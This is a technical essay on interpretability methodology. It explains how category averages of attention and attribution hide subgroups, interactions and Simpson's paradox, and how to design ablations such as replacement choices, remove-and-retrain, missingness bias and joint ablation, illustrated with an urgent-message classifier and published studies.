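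*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention and measured the model's attention to each. The kind with the highest average attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less attention. This shows that high attention isn't sufficient for an effect, but the comparison covers only 36 matched cases and one layer, so it can't establish how often high attention occurs without one.

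In other tests, researchers removed the mechanism that was supposed to produce the attention pattern. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) describes a mechanism for directing a small language model's attention towards concepts that help to answer a question. With the mechanism on, pairs of relevant concepts received 2.758 times as much attention as other pairs, and the ratio was above 1 for all 197 questions on which the researchers could compute it. With the mechanism off, the ratio was 2.759, so the model's attention already favoured these pairs. Part of this preference came from the distance between the words, since comparing pairs of similar distance and excluding pairs inside a single concept lowered the ratio to 2.03.

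The mechanism had almost no effect because the numbers it added to the raw scores averaged 0.002, while the raw scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. None of the 200 answers changed. When Duggal and colleagues made the added numbers 1,000 times larger, 122 answers changed, but their average quality fell and so did the attention ratio. Any category average presented as the effect of a training method or design needs at least a comparison with the same average from a version without it.

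In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) corrupted the input to the attention maps by shuffling the token vectors, adding noise to the raw scores, and swapping positions. The resulting maps still seemed to show grammatical relations between words. The paper gives no figures for this test, so the result is a reason for caution about judging maps by eye, but it doesn't show how much the averages would change.

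Decision flips have a weakness too, because they miss real effects that are too small to change the answer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) replaced the output of one attention layer with the output from a different prompt. The model switched to the answer that the other prompt implied in only 1 of 80 pairs. Replacing everything the model had computed up to that layer made it switch in 29. The attention replacement still raised the score of the other answer, by about a seventh as much as the full replacement did. The 84 to 90% of documents without a flip in Serrano and Smith's test may likewise include many with small effects, so an analyst should report the change in the score next to the flip rate.

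Another control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, recommends testing explanations this way. It reviews evidence that attribution maps can look sensible even when the network's weights have been randomised. For the urgent-message classifier, small random weights would make all raw scores nearly equal, so each part of the message would receive about the share expected from its token count. The trained classifier's shares are clearly different, so it learned to favour the subject line, although this doesn't show that any decision depends on the subject line.

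## Finding differences that the category average hides

Averaged over the 100 flagged messages, the urgent-message classifier gave 0.40 of its attention to the subject line, 0.40 to the body and 0.20 to the footer. Message by message, the shares fall into three groups:

| Messages | Subject line | Body | Footer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
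| Average of all 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Only the 20 messages in the last group have shares that match the averages. In each of the other 80, the subject line's share and the body's share are each 0.30 above or below their averages. The footer's share is 0.20 in every message, so its average is accurate for all 100.

Suppose the classifier has learned to attend to deadlines. Of 100 senders, 40 put the deadline in the subject line, 40 in the body, and 20 in both. Someone who saw only the table of averages would think the classifier splits its attention evenly between the subject line and body of a typical message, and would have no reason to suspect that deadlines are involved.

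### What an average can hide

Sorting tokens by message part would reveal a mixture of strategies in these messages. A mixture appears as a distribution with separate peaks and few examples near the average. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows a mixture in a neural network that recognises ships. The most relevant area was the wheelhouse in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others, but the average over all pictures highlighted only the centre of the image.

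An average can also hide an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on another. The word "today" might raise the urgency score in a message about a server failure and lower it in a message about lunch. Its average attribution would then be close to zero, because the positive and negative attributions cancel. An analyst can recognise an interaction when a word's attribution varies widely between messages and another feature of the message predicts its value.

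A rare subgroup hardly moves the average. If the footer received 0.20 of the attention in 98 messages and 0.90 in 2, the average would be 0.214 and the standard deviation about 0.10, neither of which looks alarming. The two messages would be obvious in a list of the highest values, so the most extreme examples in each row are worth reading.

When an analyst compares two averages, the difference may come from a changed mix of inputs. Suppose another classifier accepts or rejects documents, and the analyst compares how much attention the title gets in each class:

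| | Short documents | Long documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 documents, share 0.30 | 20 documents, share 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Rejected | 20 documents, share 0.35 | 80 documents, share 0.15 | 0.19 |

The title gets more attention in rejected documents than in accepted ones of the same length, but less when averaged over all lengths. This is another example of Simpson's paradox. Most rejected documents are long, and the title gets a smaller share of the attention in long documents.

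The analyst can work out how much of the difference comes from length. If half of the documents in each class were short, the averages would be 0.20 for accepted and 0.25 for rejected documents, a difference of +0.05. The actual difference is −0.07, so the mix of lengths accounts for −0.12. This can also be calculated directly. The proportion of short documents is 0.60 lower among the rejected ones, and the title gets 0.20 more attention in short documents than in long ones, so the mix lowers the rejected average by 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 relative to the accepted average.

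The overall figures correctly measure how much attention the title gets in the documents that the classifier rejects. To test whether rejection itself goes with more attention to the title, a researcher should compare documents of the same length. Even then, the two classes could differ in some other way, such as language or subject.

### Measuring the spread

The simplest check is to plot every message's share for each row of the table. For the subject line, the plot has peaks at 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70, and the standard deviation is 0.27. For the footer, all 100 values are the same.

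The analyst can then test whether some known property of the messages accounts for the spread. For any division into groups,

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

where larger groups count for more in both terms. Suppose 50 of the flagged messages came through a web form and 50 by e-mail. Of the web-form messages, 36 have most of their attention on the subject line, 4 have it on the body, and 10 split it evenly. For e-mail, the 36 and the 4 are the other way round. The subject line's average share is then 0.592 for the web form and 0.208 for e-mail. The variance between these averages is 0.037, and the total variance is 0.072, so the channel accounts for 51% of it.

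The position of the deadline accounts for all the variation in shares, because every message within a deadline group has the same shares. The channel partly predicts that position, perhaps because the web form asks for a deadline in its subject field. An analyst who grouped messages only by channel would have found a real difference, but the averages would still fit few messages. The web-form average of 0.592 matches no message in that group.

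The predicted class is a good property to try early. When Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights for diabetes records, the effect differed greatly by class. Other obvious candidates are length, language, source and date.

### Clustering the maps

An analyst who has no candidate property can instead group the attributions and look at what the members of each group have in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues do this for images with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

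SpRAy starts with an attribution for every pixel of every image. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute these with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's output backwards through the layers. Each unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

where R_j is the score of unit j in the next layer and z_ij is what unit i contributed to it. A unit that supplied a third of unit j's input therefore gets a third of its score. The pixel scores add up to the output.

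The researchers shrink each map to 20 × 20 cells and link it to the maps most similar to it. They then use the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian to look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the outside. In its basic form, this matrix is L = D − W, where W records which maps are linked and D records how many links each map has. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so four groups instead produce four eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. Finally, a person looks at examples from each group.

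Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises local patterns in an image. It was trained on a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. On horses, its average precision was 80.5%, almost as high as a neural network's 81.6%.

The maps for horse pictures fell into four groups. The relevant area was the horse and rider in one group, the wooden hurdles of a riding competition in another, and a source tag in the remaining two. The source tag was a line of text naming the website the picture came from, and about a fifth of the horse pictures had one. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer labelled it a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

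The average map showed high relevance along the bottom of the image and in the bottom left corner, which was a sign of the problem. But it couldn't show that the corner mattered in only some pictures and the hurdles in others. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps by position, and the tag appears in different places in portrait and landscape pictures, so the number of groups doesn't necessarily equal the number of strategies.

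SpRAy also showed that the neural network used padding as evidence of an aeroplane. Some aeroplane pictures had this padding, usually plain blue sky, at the edges to make them square. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the problem when they looked through the maps by eye.

Text needs a different kind of map, because the twelfth token of one message doesn't correspond to the twelfth token of another. The analyst can instead cluster the shares of the subject line, body and footer. This would separate the three groups of urgent messages, but it can't distinguish a message with a deadline in its subject line from one with the word "outage" there. Doing that would require categories based on the words themselves.

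The method also takes a lot of manual work. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, note that earlier studies had mostly applied SpRAy to data sets with only hundreds of examples. They automated more of the process so they could use it on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures.

### Regional effects

Another approach divides the inputs by their features, so each group has a description from the start. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, GADGET, for models that take tabular data. In its simplest version, the analyst takes one example, varies a single feature while keeping the others fixed, and plots the model's output. Repeating this for every example gives a set of curves, and their average is a partial dependence plot, a common way to show a feature's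 effect.

Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 simulated examples. The correct output was 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ was above zero and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, plus some noise. The average curve for x₁ was almost flat, as if x₁ had no influence, although the curves for individual examples rose or fell steeply.

GADGET measures how much an average curve hides. It first subtracts each curve's own mean, so that examples with generally higher outputs don't count as different. If h_i(x) is the resulting curve for example i, the heterogeneity in a region A is

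R(A) = Σ_x Σ_{i in A} (h_i(x) − h_A(x))²

where h_A(x) is the average curve in that region. Take four examples from the simulation, two with x₃ above zero and two below. At x₁ = 1, two of the ideal curves are at +3 and two at −3, so the average is 0 and this point adds 4 × 9 = 36 to the heterogeneity. If the analyst divides the examples at x₃ = 0, each curve matches the average of its region and the heterogeneity is 0.

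GADGET tries every split on every feature the analyst allows, keeps the one that leaves the least heterogeneity, and repeats the search within each region. In the simulation, it made a single split near x₃ = 0. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity if the allowed features include every feature involved in the interactions. But a region with only one example also has no heterogeneity, so lower heterogeneity doesn't by itself justify a split.

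*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter test, available in a software package of the same name. Its example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The average curve for the time of day hides two patterns. The model predicts peaks at commuting times on working days and a single peak for leisure trips on other days. Individual curves typically differ from the average by 96 rentals, and splitting by working day, temperature and year reduces this to 55.

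The Effector package accepts a split only if the resulting curves reproduce more of the variation in the model's predictions. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance, and the accepted splits increased this to 90.2%. Splitting the curve for the year would have added 2.6 percentage points as the only split, but Effector rejected it because it added nothing once the curve for the time of day had been split.

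To use either method on messages, an analyst would have to turn them into a table, with columns such as the position of the deadline, the length and the channel. Neither method would reveal an interaction with a feature that has no column. The curves also describe changes in the output, not in attention. To study attention, the analyst can replace h_i(x) with a message's attention share, which makes R(A) the variance within the group multiplied by the number of messages.

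### Groups of patients

Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, asked whether a neural network uses the same parts of the eye to detect diabetic eye disease in patients of different ethnic groups. They scaled each attribution map to sum to 1, averaged the maps within each group and compared the averages:

similarity = 1 − JS(average map of group 1, average map of group 2)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and at most 1. With one attribution method, each group's average similarity to the other four was between 0.89 and 0.92. Yet the network detected 77% of disease cases among patients of Indian origin and 54% among Caucasian patients.

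Individual maps were much less similar to the average of their own group, with scores of 0.53 to 0.57, so the average map is a poor guide to any one patient's image. Djoumessi and Berens point out that the variation was about the same in every group and take this as support for comparing the averages.

But two groups of images can have the same average map and the same variation around it even if no map appears in both groups. Suppose the network attends evenly to either the top or the bottom half of each image in one group, and to either the left or the right half in the other. If both options are equally common in each group, both average maps are uniform, and every map is equally far from its group's average. The similarity score would then be 1. Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge that the score may miss differences between individuals, and clustering the maps would be one way to look for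 them.

The disease was present in 45.5% of the images from patients of Indian origin but only 16.5% of those from Asian patients, so the averages could differ because the groups had different proportions of mild and severe cases. The paper checked for this by comparing only images with the same grade of disease. The same attribution method gave scores of 0.79 to 0.87 for grade 1 and 0.87 to 0.90 for grade 2, so the similarity between groups doesn't come only from the mix of grades.

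All of these comparisons use images that the network classified correctly. They leave out the missed cases, which would help explain why detection rates differ.

### Groups based on errors or dialogue acts

An analyst can also look for hidden groups in a model's mistakes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that separates the training examples it gets right from those it gets wrong, then trains a specialised part for each set. In a collection of bird pictures, most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. A network that relies on the background will misclassify the exceptions, so they should collect among the errors.

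The share of errors that come from exceptions, meaning pictures with an unusual background, depends on how common they are and how consistently the model follows the background. If 95% of the pictures have the usual background and the model follows the background 98% of the time, the exceptions it gets wrong make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of all pictures. Its mistakes on ordinary pictures make up 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. Exceptions are therefore 5% of the pictures but 72% of the errors.

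The method put 82% of the land birds shown on water in the branch for difficult examples. Across five data sets, the share of such minority groups placed there ranged from 47% to 84%. The method can merge very small branches into their larger neighbours, so it may lose the rarest groups.

Errors and attributions reveal different groups. The horse pictures with source tags would not have stood out among the errors, because the tag helped the classifier get them right. The urgent messages would not have stood out either if the classifier flagged all 100 correctly.

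Averaging over smaller categories may be useful even without searching for hidden groups. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, explain a classifier that detects whether a customer's messages come from a person or a language model. They argue that averages over the whole data set are not relevant enough to individual messages, so they average by dialogue act, which is what the speaker is doing, such as stating the area where they want a hotel.

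For each dialogue act, the system collects the matching pieces of text, scores their words and phrases, and lists the highest-scoring ones separately for human writers and language models. For a new message, it identifies the dialogue acts and adds up the scores from the relevant lists. The result fits the message better than a list for the whole data set would, but the scores still come from other messages. About 70% of survey respondents preferred the full reports, which also contain explanations in words, to plain attributions. This shows that the reports were easier to use, but it doesn't test whether the finer averages are more accurate.

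### Averages over several trained models

Researchers also average attributions over several trained models, in the hope of getting a more stable list. Suppose the company trains its classifier twice and lists the two most important words:

| Word | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadline | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| today | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| outage | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| refund | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

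The two highest averages belong to "deadline" and "outage", but neither model uses both words.

Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, found this problem in research on cancer genes. Such studies often train many models, average the importance of each gene and report the top 50. Bensmail rebuilt one published workflow and trained its model on 20 resampled versions of the data. No model's own top 50 shared more than 23 genes with the averaged list, and no gene on that list was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

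A second test had a milder result. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 settings for regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. The averaged list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest model. But which model was closest depended on the range of settings averaged. The middle of that range and the closest model's setting had a rank correlation of 0.92.

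This choice affected which genes appeared in the results. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits of the data for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models, although the two kinds of model differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. It didn't appear in any of 50 simulated reports that averaged over a conventional range. Bensmail recommends reporting how much of an averaged list any single model contains.

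An average over models can show which genes tend to matter across those models. It is the wrong evidence for a claim about one classifier, so an auditor of the company's system needs the scores of the version the company runs.

### When the average is enough

Splitting the data isn't always worthwhile. The footer's average of 0.20 describes every flagged message, so splitting adds nothing to that row. In the bicycle example, a single curve was enough for the year, the second most important feature. The neural network's maps for horses also formed one main group, unlike the Fisher vector classifier's. The average is also enough if the question is only how much attention goes to footers in total, however much the messages vary.

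Unnecessary splitting can also produce false groups. A random division of n messages into k groups accounts for (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. With 100 messages, this is 1% for two groups but 19% for 20 groups. If dividing the messages by 20 senders accounts for 19% of the variance, it does no better than an average random division.

Clustering needs an even stricter standard, because it chooses the groups to fit the scores. If the shares follow a single bell-shaped curve, splitting them at the mean gives two clusters that account for 64% of the variance. The same split would work about as well on new messages, so finding the same clusters there is weak evidence that two separate groups exist.

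In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on nine image data sets whose hidden groups they already knew. Eight of them had 1,000 images each, with some groups as small as 10. SpRAy worked well when the hidden feature was background brightness, and 82% to 100% of the images in each group it found belonged there. It did much worse on photographs of faces where the hidden feature was a watermark's opacity. SpRAy put 30 faces in a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of them belonged there. For four of the nine data sets, Delzer and Bender couldn't get groups good enough to use in their experiments.

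Sometimes the maps grouped by a different feature. In one set of tissue images, they grouped by a black bar that covered part of a few pictures. In a set of portraits, they grouped by background colour, although the researchers were looking for gender. Such groups could still reflect what the network used. The black bar appeared in only one class, so the network may have relied on it. The clusters alone can't show whether it did, and the analyst would need to remove the bar and measure the change in the output.

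Delzer and Bender almost never got usable groups from automatic clustering, so they drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. One of their plotting methods also tended to split the largest group into several. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups. Herbinger and colleagues also warn that clustering the curves first and explaining the clusters afterwards can be misleading.

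The best protection is to turn the suspected groups into a prediction and test it on new data. The analyst could study 50 of the flagged messages and write down a rule based on the text: the subject line will get 0.70 of the attention if the deadline is only there, 0.10 if it is only in the body, and 0.40 if it is in both. The rule's success on the other 50 messages is

1 − Σ (actual share − predicted share)² / Σ (actual share − average share)²

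A value near 1 means the rule predicts the shares well. A value of 0 or less means the overall average would have predicted them at least as well. Because the rule uses the text and not the attention weights, dividing a single bell-shaped distribution at an arbitrary point would fail this test unless the text predicted the shares.

Small groups make all of these checks less reliable. The standard error of a group's average is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of messages. With a standard deviation of 0.27, the standard error is 0.04 for 50 messages and 0.12 for 5. If 20 senders each wrote 5 of the flagged messages and the sender made no difference, the highest and lowest of their 20 averages would typically be about 0.4 apart.

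Noise may also explain one result of the eye study. With one of its two attribution methods, Asian patients with grade 1 disease had a similarity score of 0.79, the lowest of the five groups. The data set has only 321 such images. About 48 would be in the test set, and the average map uses only those the network classified correctly. An average of so few maps will differ from the other groups' averages partly by chance. Comparing random samples of the same size from a larger group would show how low the score can fall without any real difference.

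The group of urgent messages with a deadline in both parts is also small. If the analyst splits the 100 messages in half, about 10 messages from this group are available for developing the rule and 10 for testing it. If their shares varied as much as those of real messages usually do, the analyst would need to collect more messages of this kind before reporting a separate average for them.

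## Designing the ablation

Of the 100 urgent messages, 40 have a deadline only in the subject line, 40 only in the body and 20 in both, and the classifier's attention goes to the deadline wherever it appears. To find out whether the classifier's decisions also depend on the deadline, the analyst has to remove parts of the messages and run the classifier again. Different ways of removing a part can give opposite results for the same message.

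### A fixed classifier or a retrained one

If the company wants to know whether its current classifier would still flag these messages without their subject lines, the analyst removes the subject lines and runs that classifier. If the company wants to know whether it could build a classifier that never sees subject lines, perhaps for privacy reasons, the analyst also removes them from the training messages, trains a new classifier and measures its accuracy.

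*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, a well-known test that uses retraining to compare attribution methods on images. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers then replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They train five networks for each setting because training results vary. The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall as they replace more pixels.

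Their results with random pixels show why they retrain networks on the altered images. A standard image network had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen images like these.

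However, ROAR doesn't show what the original network used. As Hooker and colleagues point out, the retrained network is a different model, and its accuracy can stay high because other pixels supply the same information. The original network might have relied entirely on the removed pixels.

Their test on artificial data illustrates the difference. Only 4 of its 16 features depended on the label, and all 16 shared a source of noise. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining gave a misleading result. But the original model may really have used the uninformative features to cancel the noise. Three features are enough to show how, with z as the signal and η as the noise:

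x₁ = z + η, x₂ = z + 2η, x₃ = η

A model that computes x₁ − x₃ recovers z exactly. It relies on x₃, although x₃ contains no information about z. Replacing x₃ with its average, 0, changes the output to z + η. A model retrained without x₃ can still recover z exactly by computing 2x₁ − x₂.

The same limit applies to Wiegreffe and Pinter's retraining with equal attention weights, which showed that some networks could do without learned ones. ROAR may also be unreliable for its original purpose, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR's scores related to blurriness. An auditor who wants to know what the company's classifier uses should test that classifier without retraining it.

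### What to put in place of the removed part

A fixed classifier still needs an input, so the analyst has to decide what takes the place of the missing part:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | How the result can differ from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The words and their positions | The other words, now closer together | The text may be unusually short or ungrammatical |
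| Mask token | The words | Their number and positions | The token may be rare or absent in training |
| Zero | The part's numbers | Its place in the input, and often its attention weight | Zeros may never occur, or may have a meaning of their own |
| Mean | Whatever is specific to this input | Whatever most inputs share | The average may match no real input |
| Sample from another input | This input's content | The usual format, and any signal common in the data | The parts may contradict each other |
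| Blocked attention | The direct route from the part to chosen positions | Information that other positions have already picked up | The remaining attention weights are larger than usual |

In the flagged message from the earlier removal test, the subject line, body and footer have attention shares of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 and mean token scores of 3, 1 and 2, so the full score is 2. Deleting the body raised the score to 2.67 because more attention went to the subject line. Setting the body's value vectors to zero lowers the score to 1.60 because the body still receives 0.40 of the attention but now adds nothing. Deletion compares the body with the rest of the message, while zeroing compares it with a value of zero. In this classifier, the fall in score after zeroing a part always equals that part's contribution, so zeroing adds no information to the table of contributions.

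Zero can also be a meaningful value. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can be a sign of disease that filling in zeros would leave in place. They instead use a generative model to create a healthy version of the patient's recording, and measure attributions relative to it. Messages can have the same problem. If automatic alarms arrive without a subject line, the classifier may have learned that an empty subject line means "urgent", and deleting the subject line would then add evidence of urgency.

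Researchers who ablate a part of the model, such as an attention head, often replace its output with an average over many inputs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that this is less likely than zeroing to produce values that never occur in normal operation. But averaging preserves whatever the head does regardless of context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced every head in three language models with its average behaviour for the kinds of token involved. This made no difference to how well the models predicted real text early in training, but it did once they had begun to use context. The early result shows that the heads' average behaviour was enough at that stage, which is compatible with the heads doing something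 useful.

Replacing an output with one from another input avoids averages that match no real input, but one sample isn't enough. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced a layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. On average, this removed almost all of the layer's direct effect, but the results varied substantially between prompts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a single scale. Suppose a component of the model has the value a on an input and a′ on a matching input from the opposite class, with m halfway between them. Replacing the component's value with v then has the dose

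λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the component its value for the opposite class. If a component has the value 3 on an urgent message and 1 on a matching non-urgent message, then m is 2 and the dose is v − 2. Zeroing the component gives a dose of −2, well past its value for the other message. Replacing it with a dataset average of 2.5 gives a dose of +0.5, which keeps half the difference. Zeroing would probably have a larger effect, but only because it is a bigger change.

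Blocking attention instead targets a connection between parts. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) used it on two models that choose between two descriptions of a video. To stop chosen words from attending to the video, they set the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero. They did this in every layer, separately for each region of the text, and then for nouns, verbs and prepositions within the two descriptions. The models took in visual information mainly while processing the descriptions, and nouns were especially important. A text-only run is a useful comparison because blocking one region leaves other routes from the video open. Both models did worse without the video, so the text alone wasn't enough.

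In the simple message classifier, blocking attention to the subject line has the same effect as deleting it, but in a model with many layers, blocking attention to it only in the last layer would leave any subject-line information that earlier layers had already mixed into the body.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An unfamiliar input can change a decision even if the analyst removes nothing important. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a network correctly finds a tumour. When other areas are masked and the tumour is left visible, the prediction changes to "healthy". An analyst who treated every changed decision as evidence of reliance would conclude that the network had used the masked areas to find the tumour.

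These errors aren't random, since masking tends to push predictions towards "healthy". Researchers call this missingness bias, and measure it by randomly masking parts of many inputs and comparing how often the model predicts each class:

bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) × ln(p_masked(c) / p_intact(c))

If the message classifier flags 50% of intact messages and 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.8 × ln(1.6) = 0.19. It is 0 if the two percentages are the same. The formula assumes that random masking shouldn't change the percentage flagged, but random masking removes some deadlines, so flagging fewer messages could be correct. Masking only words that can't matter, as in the tumour example, gives clearer evidence of bias.

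Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by applying a learned linear formula to the model's outputs, without changing the model. This improved the explanations that two common attribution methods produced on brain scans. However, they fit the formula so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact inputs, even where the mask covers the evidence. The corrected results therefore describe the classifier together with its correction, and an auditor should also report the uncorrected results.

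Researchers disagree about why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. Hooker and colleagues argue that, without retraining the model, researchers can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the images looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the cause is clear for a single fixed model, because the researcher changed the input and the output changed. They object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

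They give the example of a model that learns to rate the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in training. The model's output for that token depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and so does any explanation based on that output. Under this objection, the ablation measures something real about the model, but not what the model learned. This makes it more convincing than the first objection.

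Hase and colleagues propose adding ablated inputs to the training data. For each example, they add a copy that has the original label but keeps only between 5% and 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six text datasets, this reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and made the models much more robust to missing tokens.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) applies the idea to a whole language model, Steerling-8B. The model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so inputs with masked words resemble its training data. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Other features of its design may also affect this figure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

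Training on ablated inputs could have the side effect of making a classifier more redundant, because recognising an urgent message from whatever words are left is easier if the classifier has learned several alternative signs of urgency. The method also can't help an auditor who receives a finished classifier, because a version trained on ablated messages would be a different model.

Sometimes the analyst can avoid the problem by choosing an ablation that produces inputs like those in real data. If many of the company's messages arrive without a footer, deleting the footer produces an ordinary message.

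### Comparing replacements and random removals

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They kept the 20% of a text's tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores. They then either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts, and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

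They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that did worse than the highest-scoring tokens, so chance would give 50%. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. If tokens from other texts fill the gaps, the score is 0.61, retention is 0.39 and the win rate is 68%.

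Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English tasks, using 500 texts for each. These are some of the win rates for attention scores:

| Model and task | Deletion | Tokens from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

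Neither replacement is always stricter. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between them moved the win rate across 55%, the level Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. Mask tokens gave even more extreme results. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with a mask token. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low figure to the meaningless outputs that masking causes in this kind of model.

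Deleting the highest-scoring tokens did worse than deleting random ones in 18 of 56 settings, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%. With 500 texts, the standard error can be as large as 2.2 points, so the highest of these may not differ from chance. Others were clearly below chance, the lowest at 29.5%.

Removing almost anything damages a prediction, so none of this would have been visible without random sets. In a related test on written reasoning, an older measure without a random comparison gave one model a score of 0.86 out of 1, while its win rate was only 20%. These tests remove or replace 80% of the tokens, which is much harsher than removing one part of a message. Their win rates therefore don't carry over to the urgent-message classifier, but its analyst needs the same comparison with random removals.

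### When either part is enough

Suppose three companies each have 100 flagged messages, and their classifiers all have the same average attention: 0.40 on the subject line, 0.40 on the body and 0.20 on the footer. The first company has the mixed set of messages described above, and its classifier needs only one deadline. The second company's classifier also needs only one, but all of its messages have a deadline in both the subject line and the body. The third company has messages like the second's, but its classifier requires both deadlines. The analyst deletes parts of the messages and counts the decision flips:

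| Classifier and messages | Subject line removed | Body removed | Footer removed | Subject line and body removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deadline is enough, mixed messages | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| One deadline is enough, every message has two | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both deadlines required, every message has two | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows that the second company's classifier always needs a deadline in either the subject line or the body. If the company's analyst removed only one part at a time, they would miss this redundancy, because no decision would change and the classifier would seem to need none of the three parts. Finding it requires removing parts together (joint ablation).

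The interaction between two parts is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing the first + effect of removing the second)

The interaction between the subject line and the body is 100 − 80 = +20 points at the first company, 100 − 0 = +100 at the second and 100 − 200 = −100 at the third. A positive interaction suggests that one part can stand in for the other, and a negative one suggests that the classifier needs both. The first company's +20 is also an average over two kinds of message, since it comes entirely from the 20 messages with two deadlines and the other 80 have no interaction.

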